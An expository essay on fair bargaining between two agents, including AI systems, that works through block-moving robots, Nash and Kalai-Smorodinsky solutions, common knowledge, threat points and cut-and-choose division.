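# Verifying Fairness Between Two AI Agents: Bargaining, Private Preferences and Commitment

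## The joint arrangement and the three things to check

Two agents face a bargaining problem when both can gain by acting together and there is more than one way to do it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to further an objective, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system acting for either. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Its examples include trade between two nations and wage talks between an employer and a union. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists things AI agents might bargain over, including computing power, legal settlements, and the specification of a successor system that two parties train together.

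Each side of such a bargain knows its own preferences, but it needs evidence about the other side's preferences and about what the other side will do after the deal is made. A small example with two robots shows the whole difficulty.

### Two robots and one plan

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes two robots that move blocks between slots on a table. A white block stands in slot 1, a black block in slot 2 and two grey blocks in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2 and Agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, each resting on another block rather than on the table. Each pick-up or put-down counts as one unit of work. The plan that achieves both goals with the least work moves each of the four blocks once, for a total of 8 units. One robot lifts the white or black block, waits, and puts it down, which takes 2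 units, and the other does the remaining 6. Either robot can take either role.

Agent 1 would bear an expected cost of at most 3 to reach its goal, and agent 2 at most 6. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call these figures the worths of the two goals, and an agent's gain is its worth minus its expected cost. Agent 1 would never accept the heavy role outright, since it would pay 6 for something worth 3. So the robots draw lots. If agent 1 gets the light role with probability p, its expected cost is 2p + 6(1 − p), and its gain is

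3 − (6 − 4p) = 4p − 3.

Agent 2 has the other role each time, so its gain is

6 − (2 + 4p) = 4 − 4p.

Agent 1 breaks even or gains when p is at least 3/4, and agent 2 does so for every p up to 1, so any p from 3/4 to 1 is acceptable to both. At p = 7/8, each gains 1/2. A joint arrangement is a plan of this kind, which specifies what each agent does and gets and may include a lottery.

The gains are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to every prospect, including gambles, so that the agent prefers the prospect with the higher number. Nash lists a few assumptions about consistent ranking that are enough for such a function to exist. The utility of a gamble is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so we can measure utility from an agent's choices. For example, we can set the utility of an agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. If the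 agent is indifferent between some middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has utility 0.7.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the preferences they represent, so preferences alone cannot determine whether one unit for agent 1 equals one unit for agent 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid this problem by assuming that the robots' designers can convert both sets of utilities into common units, which in the example are block operations.

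The disagreement point is what each agent gets if there is no arrangement. Nash sets it at zero for both sides, as does the robot example, where failed talks leave the blocks as they were. That is a substantive claim about the world. Alone at the table, either robot could reach its goal in two operations by using the other's block as a base. If agent 2 could do this when talks failed, it would gain 4 without a deal, while no p that agent 1 accepts gives agent 2 more than 1.

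The surplus is the total gain over the disagreement point. The robots' worths add up to 9 and the plan costs 8, so the surplus is 1 whatever the value of p. The lottery only determines how the agents divide it. For example, raising p from 3/4 to 7/8 shifts half a unit from agent 2 to agent 1. Adding the agents' gains makes sense here only because of the assumption that they are in common units.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example in which both agents prefer tossing a coin for unequal roles to taking equal ones, even though the equal roles look fairer. The agents can reach one acceptable state through roles that take 6 and 3 units of work, or another through roles that take 5 each. If they toss a fair coin for the unequal roles, each expects to do 4.5 units of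 work instead of 5.

In the robot example, every p is efficient among lotteries over the joint plan, because one robot's gain is always the other's loss. But Zlotkin and Rosenschein also allow agents to toss a coin to decide whose goal is achieved, leaving the other's unmet. For the two robots, a fair coin gives agent 1 a half chance of gaining 3 − 2 = 1 and agent 2 a half chance of gaining 6 − 2 = 4, so their expected gains are 1/2 and 2. Agent 1 does as well as it does at p = 7/8, and agent 2 does much better, so the deal at p = 7/8 is efficient only among deals that achieve both goals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein find the same effect in a larger block puzzle, where a gamble that leaves one goal unmet raises each agent's expected gain from 2 to 4. They attribute the effect to goals that are worth little more than the effort of achieving them.

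### Fairness, truth and performance

Suppose agent 1 proposes p = 7/8. Agent 2 has three things to find out before it accepts:

- Are the terms fair, given what both agents want?
- Are the preferences that agent 1 has stated, and the outside options it claims to have if talks fail, the true ones?
- Will agent 1 carry out its part?

These come apart in every direction. Take p = 1, with both worths stated truthfully and both robots certain to perform. Agent 1 always has the light role and gains 1, while agent 2 always has the heavy role and gains nothing. Agent 2 has no reason to refuse, since it loses nothing either, but few people would call the terms fair. (Which terms do deserve the name is a matter for bargaining solutions, the rules that pick one outcome from those available.)

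Suppose the terms split the stated surplus equally and both robots keep every promise, but agent 1's goal is worth more to it than the 3 it declared. The actual surplus is then split unequally. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that agents have a motive to understate their worth in this way, because the agent with the lower worth ends up with less expected work. Reliable performance doesn't fix this, because it only guarantees that both robots will carry out a bargain based on false numbers.

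Performance can fail even when nobody has hidden anything. At p = 7/8, agent 1 draws the heavy role one time in eight. It then owes 6 for a goal worth 3. Although the arrangement was worth having before the draw, agent 1 would now do better to walk away, at least if walking away leaves it at zero. Zlotkin and Rosenschein recognize this but assume that agents follow the contract anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells an older case of the same kind from David Hume. Two neighbouring farmers each need help with the harvest, and their corn ripens at different times. Both would benefit from helping each other. But the farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, and by the time she needed help in return, her neighbour would have nothing more to gain from her. She foresees that he won't help her, so she doesn't help him, and part of both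 crops rots. Neither farmer disputes the terms or lies about what they want.

The founding models of bargaining focus on the terms of a deal by assuming that the agents' preferences are known and that each agent will do what it agreed. Nash's two bargainers each fully know the other's tastes. His later paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), supposes that the agreed plan is enforceable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein let worths be private in part of their work, but they keep commitments binding throughout. DiGiovanni's recent model explicitly assumes full credibility and no private information. He expects that relaxing these two assumptions would not change much about the most promising ways to prevent conflict between AIs. That may be right for his purpose, but an agent deciding whether to accept a particular deal needs to know whether both assumptions hold.

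According to a well-known argument from online forums on AI alignment, any conflict has just two parts, bargaining (choosing which efficient outcome to aim for) and enforcement (reaching it without cheating). Bargaining is the hard part, because nobody has found a generally accepted way to choose among efficient outcomes, or even to distinguish bargaining clearly from extortion. Enforcement should be easy for AIs, because they can inspect each other's source code. They could also build a new AI together, give it all their resources, and have it maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions.

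The division is useful, but it doesn't include a check on whether the agents report their preferences truthfully. The joint successor takes two utility functions as its inputs, and if one agent submits a false one, the successor will pursue it as submitted. Inspecting an agent's code would reveal its preferences if the program states its utility function explicitly. It is much less clear that inspection would reveal preferences spread through a large trained network, so a system of that kind needs a separate check that the utility function it submits is true.

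### Reciprocal alignment

A successful arrangement brings two agents into reciprocal alignment. Their objectives still differ, but each acts according to a weighted sum of the two that gives the other's objective the weight they agreed on.

In the robot example, the agreed weight is a probability. Suppose a joint successor instead added up the two robots' gains with fixed weights. The sum would be highest when the agent with the larger weight always had the light role, and with equal weights all values of p would tie, so no fixed weights single out p = 7/8. The forum argument's solution to such ties is to draw the weights at random. A draw that favours agent 1 seven times in eight reproduces the deal exactly, and agent 1 honours the agreed weight by taking up the heavy role whenever the draw goes against it.

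Reciprocal alignment does not require shared goals. Agent 1 does not care where the black block ends up, and keeping the deal would not change that. Likewise, in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's definition of a joint plan, each agent is committed only to its own goals and its own part of the plan. Other work in AI had used the term for agents with a common goal, each of which would keep pursuing it if the other dropped out.

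Reciprocal alignment also differs from trust, which is a belief about how the other agent will behave. Agent 2 may trust a partner that is about to defect, or distrust one that will keep its word through the last block. Verification aims to make the belief match the behaviour. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) is about a related problem, whether alignment can last in an evolving population of interacting AI agents. Reciprocal alignment is narrower because it is a relation between two agents under one arrangement, and it does not cover whether either agent's objective is good for anyone else.

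### What each knows and what both know together

The deal can stall even when all three answers are yes and each agent has established them. Suppose each agent's program is sound, meaning it will do its part whenever it expects the other to do the same. Each agent has privately inspected the other's program and knows it is sound, but agent 1 does not know whether agent 2 has made its inspection. If agent 2 has not, it has no reason to expect agent 1 to do its part and will leave its arm at rest. Because agent 1 cannot rule this out, it leaves its own arm at rest. Agent 2 reasons the same way, so no block moves.

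They have mutual knowledge, meaning that each knows the fact, but they lack common knowledge. For that, each must also know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student may have heard the news and think that she alone has heard it. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

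Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write E for "everyone knows", E² for "everyone knows that everyone knows", and so on; common knowledge means that every level holds. They use an old puzzle to show that a single level can determine what agents can do. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's but not their own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. Neither can at the first question. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes at once. So she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes at the second question. Without the announcement, neither would ever have found out, because as far as Alice knew, Bob might have answered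 no because he saw no mud and did not know that anyone was muddy. Telling each child in private would not have helped.

The method two bargaining agents use for verification matters as well as the result. If each inspects in secret, they only reach E, where both know the result. If they exchange results openly, they can move further towards common knowledge. Halpern and Moses give the handshake that seals an agreement as an everyday sign that both parties have common knowledge of it.

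Suppose agent 1 tells agent 2 that its inspection went well, over a channel that may lose messages. Agent 1 does not know that the message arrived until agent 2 confirms it, and agent 2 does not know that the confirmation arrived until agent 1 confirms that. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one does not know whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses prove that agents cannot attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed, and that practical distributed systems, strictly speaking, cannot attain it at all.

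This is a smaller problem than it sounds, since many deals need only a few levels. Hume's farmer can predict that her neighbour will let her down if she knows only that he is rational and knows what is at stake, though the number of levels needed grows with the number of turns in the deal. Halpern and Moses also define weaker states, attainable in many cases, for agents that must act within a fixed time of each other, or just eventually, rather than at the same instant. The robots are probably in this position, since the one with the light role can hold its block in the air for a while without being worse off. If everything the agents know comes from one memory that both can read, whatever either of them knows is already common knowledge.

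## What counts as a fair division between two agents

Both robots would accept any p from 3/4 to 1, so they need a bargaining solution to choose among these values. A solution takes the utility pairs the agents could reach together, along with the disagreement point, and returns one of the pairs. Economists usually defend a solution by listing axioms, which are general conditions a reasonable solution should meet, and proving that only that solution meets them all. Anyone who rejects the solution then has to say which axiom is wrong.

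### Four solutions and the two robots

Let u1 and u2 be the agents' utilities under an arrangement, and d1 and d2 their utilities at the disagreement point. Four solutions come up again and again:

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the best gain each agent could have while the other still gets its disagreement utility. It picks the efficient outcome at which the two actual gains are the same fraction of these best gains.
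- The egalitarian solution picks the largest equal gains, so that u1 − d1 = u2 − d2.
- The utilitarian solution maximises the sum, u1 + u2.

The robots' gains are 4p − 3 and 4 − 4p. Their product is largest at p = 7/8, where both gains equal 1/2. Each robot's best gain is 1, so equal fractions mean equal gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions pick p = 7/8 too. The utilitarian solution ranks all these deals equally, because the surplus is always 1. (All of this leaves aside gambles that sacrifice one robot's goal, which would change the set of options.)

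The agreement on 7/8 has a general explanation. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls a solution standard if it satisfies three axioms:

- Weak Pareto optimality: no available outcome is better for both agents than the chosen one.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same when the agents swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which arrangement the rule picks.

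The robots' bargaining problem is a triangle, with no deal at one corner and each robot's best outcome at the other two. For any such triangle, every standard solution, including those of Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, is the midpoint of the side opposite the no-deal corner. This is because rescaling the utilities can make the triangle symmetric, where the solution is the efficient point with equal utilities, and undoing the rescaling maps that point to the original midpoint. The robots would also expect this midpoint on average if they tossed a coin for the right to dictate terms. Agent 1 would choose p = 1 and agent 2 would choose p = 3/4, so the average is 7/8.

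Symmetry is the most contested of these three axioms. Nash read it as an assumption that the two sides have equal bargaining skill, and Schelling (1980) argued in an appendix for abandoning it in game theory. Vartiainen (2012) shows in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* that, without symmetry, the remaining axioms of the Nash solution allow any rule that maximises a weighted product of the two agents' gains, where the exponent on each gain represents that agent's bargaining power.

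Patience is one source of such power. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two agents take turns to make offers, and both value a deal less the later it comes. As the wait between offers shrinks, the equilibrium approaches a weighted Nash solution that favours the more patient agent. If agent 1 discounts the future at half agent 2's rate, it gets two thirds of the surplus, which for the robots means p = 11/12. This may predict well how talks would end, but patience is a weak reason to call the larger share fair.

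### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

If we multiply all of agent 2's utilities by 3, its preferences stay the same, but its gain becomes 12 − 12p. The product of the gains triples at every p, so the Nash solution is still p = 7/8. Agent 2's best gain rises from 1 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives it three times agent 1's gain, which is also still at p = 7/8. But the egalitarian solution requires 4p − 3 = 12 − 12p, so p = 15/16.

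The utilitarian solution changes even more. The sum of the gains is now 9 − 8p, which falls as p rises, so among the deals both agents would accept, it is largest at p = 3/4, where agent 2 takes the whole surplus. If agent 1 could not refuse, the rule would select p = 0 and leave agent 1 with a loss of 3, because the rule does not depend on the disagreement point. The same change of unit therefore helps agent 1 under the egalitarian solution and agent 2 under the utilitarian one.

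Whether this sensitivity is a defect depends on what the factor of 3 represents. If it only changes the units of agent 2's scale, it should not change the fair division. But suppose each block operation takes three times as much electricity when agent 2 does it, and both agents' designers accept electricity as the common measure of burden. The factor then represents a real difference between the robots, but it has no effect on the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

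A claim that one agent gains more than another is an interpersonal comparison of utility. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions depend on such comparisons, which can't be made from the agents' choices alone. In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and Bill's utility rises by 12 while Jack's rises by 5. Nash chose the two utility scales separately, so the numbers have no common unit and don't show that Bill gained more.

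The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can be seen as the egalitarian solution with each agent's utility scaled so that its best gain counts as 1. Anyone who knows both utility functions can apply this convention, but it treats an agent with a trivial goal and an agent with a vital one as having equally large stakes. Some standards of fairness, such as envy-freeness, don't compare gains at all. A division is envy-free if neither agent would rather have the other's share.

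### Where the solutions part

The four solutions divide into two pairs on a slightly different problem. Two agents share one hour on a computer, and neither can use it until they agree on a schedule. Agent 1 has a half-hour job, and its gain, u1, is the fraction of the job it completes. Agent 2 can use the whole hour, and its gain, u2, is the fraction of the hour it gets. If they don't agree, both gain 0. The efficient outcomes lie on the line u2 = 1 − u1/2, with u1 between 0 and 1.

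The product u1(1 − u1/2) is largest at u1 = 1, so the Nash solution is (1, 1/2), with 30 minutes for each agent. Each agent's best gain is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (2/3, 2/3), with 20 minutes for agent 1 and 40 for agent 2. In these units, the egalitarian solution is also (2/3, 2/3). The utilitarian solution is the same as the Nash solution because the sum 1 + u1/2 is also largest at u1 = 1.

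Both divisions are defensible. If each agent gets 30 minutes, they split the time equally, but agent 1 gets everything it could want while agent 2 gets half. If agent 1 gets 20 minutes and agent 2 gets 40, each gets two thirds of what it could want. The choice between these divisions depends on two axioms.

The Nash solution relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that removing options a rule did not pick does not change its answer. If agent 1's job took the whole hour, with the same gain per minute, its utility could reach 2. The feasible utilities would then form a triangle, and every standard solution would pick the midpoint, (1, 1/2). Shortening the job to half an hour removes only the schedules that gave agent 1 more than 30 minutes, which no standard solution had picked, so under the axiom the answer stays at (1, 1/2). Nash argues that if two rational agents would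 regard an outcome as fair among many options, they should also be willing to rule out some of the other options in advance.

His proof uses the same idea. He rescales the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1), and shows that no available outcome then has a sum above 2. The available set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set in which (1, 1) is the only efficient point with equal utilities. By symmetry and efficiency, (1, 1) is the solution for the larger set, and by independence it is also the solution for the smaller one. The proof also shows that the Nash outcome is both egalitarian (equal gains) and utilitarian (the largest possible sum), but only in the rescaled units, which depend on the problem. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, found that an axiom of individual rationality (roughly, that both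 agents gain from the deal) can replace the efficiency axiom with the same result.

The main objection to independence is that options nobody picks can affect which division is fair. An agent that stops after 30 minutes makes a concession if it could have used the whole hour, but not if its job was finished. Vartiainen reports a similar criticism, that discarded alternatives may affect how the agents bargain. He finds independence more natural for an arbitrator choosing for both sides.

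Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms. They objected that under the Nash solution, an agent can lose when its opportunities improve. For example, suppose the last third of agent 1's job takes 40 minutes instead of 10. The efficient outcomes then run from (0, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) and from there to (1, 0), and the Nash solution is (2/3, 2/3). Now suppose the last third takes only 10 minutes again. Agent 2 can have at least as much time as before for any share of the job that agent 1 completes. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 1/2), and agent 2's time falls from 40 minutes to 30.

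Individual monotonicity rules this out. Under this axiom, an agent never loses from a change that leaves the other agent's best outcome unchanged and does not lower the most the first agent can get at any level of the other's utility. Kalai and Smorodinsky showed that their solution is the only standard one with this property.

But their solution can also leave an agent worse off when the options improve. Suppose the half-hour job grows to a full hour, which keeps all the old schedules and adds new ones. Agent 1's best gain doubles, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 1/2), and agent 2 loses 10 minutes. Agent 2 loses this time because agent 1 could now use the whole hour, even though agent 2 would never have agreed to give agent 1 all of it.

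Strong monotonicity requires that no agent loses when options are added, and Vartiainen gives a short proof that only the egalitarian solution combines it with efficiency and symmetry. He considers the condition too strong because it requires giving up scale invariance. The egalitarian solution can also waste resources. If we multiply agent 2's utilities by 3 in the computer example, the largest equal gains are (1, 1). Agent 1 finishes its job in 30 minutes, agent 2 stops after 20, and the machine is idle for the last 10, because using them would make agent 2's gain larger than agent 1's. The outcome is efficient only in the weak sense that no alternative is better for both. Giving agent 2 the idle minutes would avoid the waste but break strong monotonicity, because agent 2 would then lose some of its time if agent 1's job became slightly longer.

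The utilitarian solution rests instead on a result from the economist John Harsanyi. He showed in 1955 that if a group's ranking of gambles is as consistent as a single rational agent's, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Once the agents' utilities are in common units, equal treatment makes the weights equal. Critics object to applying the consistency conditions to a group, because a group that follows them gains nothing by using a lottery to allocate something indivisible. For the robots, giving agent 1 the light role every time is then exactly as good as drawing lots at p = 7/8, even though the lottery makes the deal look fair.

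| Solution | Scale invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes | no |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian (with a fixed rule for ties) | no | yes | no | no |

No standard solution satisfies both independence and individual monotonicity. As a compromise, Rachmilevitch suggests giving each agent at least the smaller of what it would get from the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the computer example, this guarantees 20 minutes to agent 1 and 30 minutes to agent 2, and leaves 10 minutes in dispute.

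### Dividing a surplus that can change hands

Most of this disagreement disappears if the agents can pay each other. Utility is transferable when one agent can give up a unit of gain and the other receives exactly one unit, as with money when neither agent is averse to risk. Suppose agent 2's block operations cost three times as much, and all costs and gains are in dollars. Without payments, the agents' largest possible total gain is $3, at p = 3/4. With payments, agent 1 can take the heavy role every time, which costs it $3 more than its goal is worth and leaves agent 2 with a gain of $12. Agent 2 then pays agent 1 $7.50, and each gains $4.50.

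Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that all the major bargaining solutions agree in this setting. The efficient outcomes form a straight line along which one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each solution gives both agents the largest possible equal increase over the disagreement point. The division therefore depends on which disagreement point is chosen, not on whether the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is used.

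Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of agents can achieve by working together, gives the same division by other methods. Let v1 and v2 be what agents 1 and 2 can each get alone, and v12 what they can get together. In the original robot example, v1 = v2 = 0 and v12 = 1.

The core is the set of divisions that no agent or group could improve on by leaving the deal. With two agents, this is every split of v12 that gives agent 1 at least v1 and agent 2 at least v2. The core therefore tests whether an agent would stay in the deal. For the robots, it is every p from 3/4 to 1, including the split that gives agent 1 everything.

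The Shapley value picks a single division by averaging what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. If agent 1 joins first it adds v1, and if it joins second it adds v12 − v2, so its share is

½ v1 + ½ (v12 − v2) = v1 + ½ (v12 − v1 − v2).

Each agent gets what it could have had alone plus half the surplus. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets out the four axioms from which the economist Lloyd Shapley derived the value:

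- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Symmetry: agents that add the same amounts get the same share.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

To see how the axioms produce the formula for two agents, we can break the game into three parts: v1, which needs only agent 1; v2, which needs only agent 2; and the surplus, which needs both. The null-player and efficiency axioms give v1 to agent 1 and v2 to agent 2. Symmetry and efficiency split the surplus equally, and linearity lets us add the three divisions. Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a principle of fairness, because it is not obvious why a fair division of two projects together should be the sum of the fair divisions of each.

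The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, where an agent's complaint is the amount by which what it could get alone exceeds what the deal gives it. With two agents, the complaints always add up to the same total, so the larger one is smallest when they are equal, which again splits the surplus in half.

Roger Myerson, another economist, found a justification for the Shapley value that does without linearity. His condition of balanced contributions is that agent 1 gains as much from agent 2's participation as agent 2 gains from agent 1's. With two agents, if x1 and x2 are their shares, this means

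x1 − v1 = x2 − v2.

The condition and efficiency together determine the Shapley value for any number of agents. The condition can also be interpreted in terms of power, because each agent would do the other the same amount of harm by leaving.

### Goods that both agents can have in full

All these rules assume that what one agent gets, the other cannot have. This assumption fails for data and trained models because agents can copy them. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) adapts balanced contributions to such resources under the name of balanced reciprocity. In its typical example, libraries or hospitals pool their data to train a model, and each receives access to the whole model or a weaker version as its reward.

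The equation has the same form as Myerson's. If M1 and M2 are the rewards when the two agents cooperate, then M1 − v1 = M2 − v2. But the rewards don't have to add up to v12, because each agent can receive anything up to the full v12. Filter and colleagues require only that at least one member of the group gets the group's full value, and that agents outside the group get what they could achieve alone. They prove that exactly one set of rewards satisfies both these requirements and balanced reciprocity. In their setting, where more data never lowers a group's value, that set also satisfies their other fairness axioms.

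Suppose agent 1's data is worth 1 alone, agent 2's is worth 2, and the pooled data is worth 3. If the agents had to divide the 3, there would be no surplus, and each would get only what its own data is worth. With copying, agent 2 gets the full 3 and agent 1 gets a version worth 2, so each gains 1. Filter and colleagues compare this with an earlier scheme that scales the Shapley value up until the largest contributor gets the full model. In its simplest form, that scheme gives agent 1 a reward of 1.5 and agent 2 a reward of 3, so agent 2 gains twice as much as agent 1.

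The obvious objection is that the partners could give agent 1 a full copy, which would raise its gain from 1 to 2 and take nothing from agent 2. Filter and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the full value would maximise welfare, but they reject it because it would leave no room for fairness. They want balance because an agent whose departure would hurt its partner more than itself can extract concessions by threatening to leave. This concern is real when the agents will deal with each other repeatedly and either can walk out. In a single exchange between two agents, half of agent 1's possible gain seems a lot to give up merely to equalise the two, unless agent 2 would otherwise refuse to share.

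### Threats and the baseline

The division that gives both agents equal gains depends on the starting point. Suppose agent 2 announces that if talks fail, it will scatter the blocks. The mess would make one unit of work for agent 1 and a fifth of a unit for agent 2, so the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −0.2). The surplus over this new point is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, or 1.1 each. That leaves agent 1 with 0.1 and agent 2 with 0.9, at p = 0.775. The threat alone raises agent 2's share from 1/2 to 0.9.

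In his original 1950 theory, Nash assumed that neither side could affect the other's well-being without its consent, which excluded threats. His 1953 paper extended the theory to include them. In this variable-threat solution, each agent first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash solution determines the deal from there. Each agent therefore chooses its threat based on how it will affect the deal.

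When gains can be transferred, the effect of a threat is easy to calculate. If the agents can achieve a total of M together and the threats would leave them with t1 and t2, agent 1 gets

(M + t1 − t2)/2

and agent 2 gets the rest. Only the difference t1 − t2 matters. A threat therefore pays whenever it would hurt the other agent more than the one making it, however much it would hurt both.

Kalai and Kalai use this fact to define the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. For each pair of actions, they calculate half the sum of the two payoffs and half the difference, player 1's payoff minus player 2's. The half-sums define a game in which the agents are a team, and the half-differences define one in which they are pure rivals. Player 1's coco value is the largest half-sum plus the half-difference that results when both agents play the rival game as well as they can. Player 2's coco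 value is the same half-sum minus that half-difference.

Their example has two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The daily profits, with vendor 1's first, are:

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
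| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 a day and vendor 2 earns $100. If they can make a binding agreement but no payments, the Nash solution with those earnings as the starting point is a coin toss for the beach, worth $420 and $140 on average. Both can earn more if payments are allowed. The largest half-sum is (600 + 80)/2 = 340. In the rivalry both vendors choose the beach, where the half-difference is (300 − 100)/2 = 100. The coco value is therefore 340 + 100 = 440 for vendor 1 and 340 − 100 = 240 for vendor 2. To reach it, vendor 1 takes the beach alone and pays vendor 2 $160 a day to stay at the airport.

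The same method gives the robots 0.1 and 0.9. Their largest half-sum is 1/2, and agent 2 lowers the half-difference to (−1 + 0.2)/2 = −0.4 by threatening to scatter the blocks. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman develop a value for any number of players that accounts for their ability to threaten each other. For two players, it equals the coco value.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, defend the coco value as efficient, fair and stable, and derive it from a list of axioms. Under one of these axioms, monotonicity in actions, an agent never does worse by having an additional action. They argue that an arbitrator should encourage agents to reveal their options, or at least not punish them for it, because this helps to find the largest total. The argument works for useful options, such as a better way to move the blocks, but the axiom also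 covers scattering the blocks, which does not raise the largest total. Agent 2's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9 only because it can now do damage.

A better argument for counting threats is that agents act on them even if a theory of fairness excludes them. If agent 2 can commit to scattering the blocks, agent 1 is better off accepting 0.1 than refusing and ending up with −1. If an arbitrator insisted on p = 7/8, agent 2 might refuse arbitration. The coco value at least lowers agent 2's payoff to reflect what agent 2 would lose by carrying out its threat. A common alternative takes as its baseline the most that each agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. For the robots that is −1 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2, so equal gains would give agent 1 nothing and agent 2 the entire surplus. Kalai and Kalai criticise this approach for ignoring whether threats are credible.

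Still, the variable-threat solution gives much better grounds for calling a division stable than for calling it fair. If threats set the baseline, every agent has a reason to acquire the means of harming its partners. Suppose agent 1 responds by acquiring an equally damaging threat. If both threats were carried out, each robot would be at −1.2, so equal gains would bring them back to 1/2 each and p = 7/8. They would have spent resources on two threats only to return to the original division, and a breakdown in talks would now leave each of them at −1.2 instead of 0.

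To leave threats out of the baseline, we need a way to recognise them. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten, whom Kalai and Kalai quote, distinguished fixed threats from variable ones. A threat is fixed if the situation determines what happens without a deal, and variable if the agents choose a form of retaliation and commit to it. This suggests setting the baseline at the payoffs the agents would get if no bargain were possible and each acted for its own sake. The vendors would both go to the beach, so their baseline is 300 and 100 and the coco value stands. Competing for customers hurts the other vendor, but neither vendor does it for that reason. Agent 2 would not scatter the blocks, since it would lose 0.2 and gain nothing, so the robots' baseline stays at zero and the fair deal at 7/8.

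In practice, the test depends on what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose, and agent 2 has a reason to misreport this. It could claim to value scattered blocks for their own sake. If its designers had given it that preference to improve its bargaining position, the claim would be true, and the test would have to take into account why agent 2 has that preference.

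## Fairness that each agent can check from its own preferences

Agent 2 cannot tell whether p = 7/8 gives both agents equal gains, because it cannot see whether agent 1 gains 1/2 or 3/2. Other standards of fairness require less information. Suppose both agents answer honestly about their own preferences but cannot see each other's. A standard is self-checkable if each agent can check its part by comparing the terms with its own preferences, and the terms are sure to meet the standard when both agents confirm their parts.

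### Cut-and-choose

The two best-known standards of this kind come from the study of fair division, which usually assumes that everyone has an equal claim to what is being divided. One is envy-freeness, under which no agent would rather have another's share. The other is proportionality, which *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division* (Plaut and Roughgarden, 2017) defines to mean that each of n agents values its share at 1/n or more of its value for the whole, or at least half when there are two agents.

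With two agents, envy-freeness and proportionality are equivalent if each agent values a bundle at the sum of the values of its parts. Otherwise, an allocation can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose each agent wants a pair of gloves and gets one glove, which is useless alone. Neither envies the other, but each has less than half the value of the pair. Now suppose an agent can use only one processor. A fast one is worth 1 to it and a slow one 1/2, so both together are worth 1. If it gets the slow one, it has half the value of the whole but envies the agent with the fast one.

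Cut-and-choose is the oldest way to reach such a division. One agent divides the whole into two parts that it values equally, and the other takes the part it prefers. *Fair Division* (Walsh, 2020) traces the method to the Book of Genesis, where Abraham and Lot use it to divide Canaan.

For example, suppose two agents share a machine for 24 hours, 12 by day and 12 by night. Agent 1 values a day hour twice as much as a night hour, and agent 2 values all hours equally. If a night hour is worth 1 to agent 1, all 24 hours are worth 36 to it. Agent 1 divides them into two parts that are each worth 18 to it, one with 9 day hours and the other with 3 day hours and all 12 night hours. Agent 2 chooses the second part because it has 15 of the 24 hours. Agent 1 knew before the choice that it would get half of the value by its own measure, and agent 2 knows that it got the part it preferred. Neither agent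 had to learn anything about the other's preferences.

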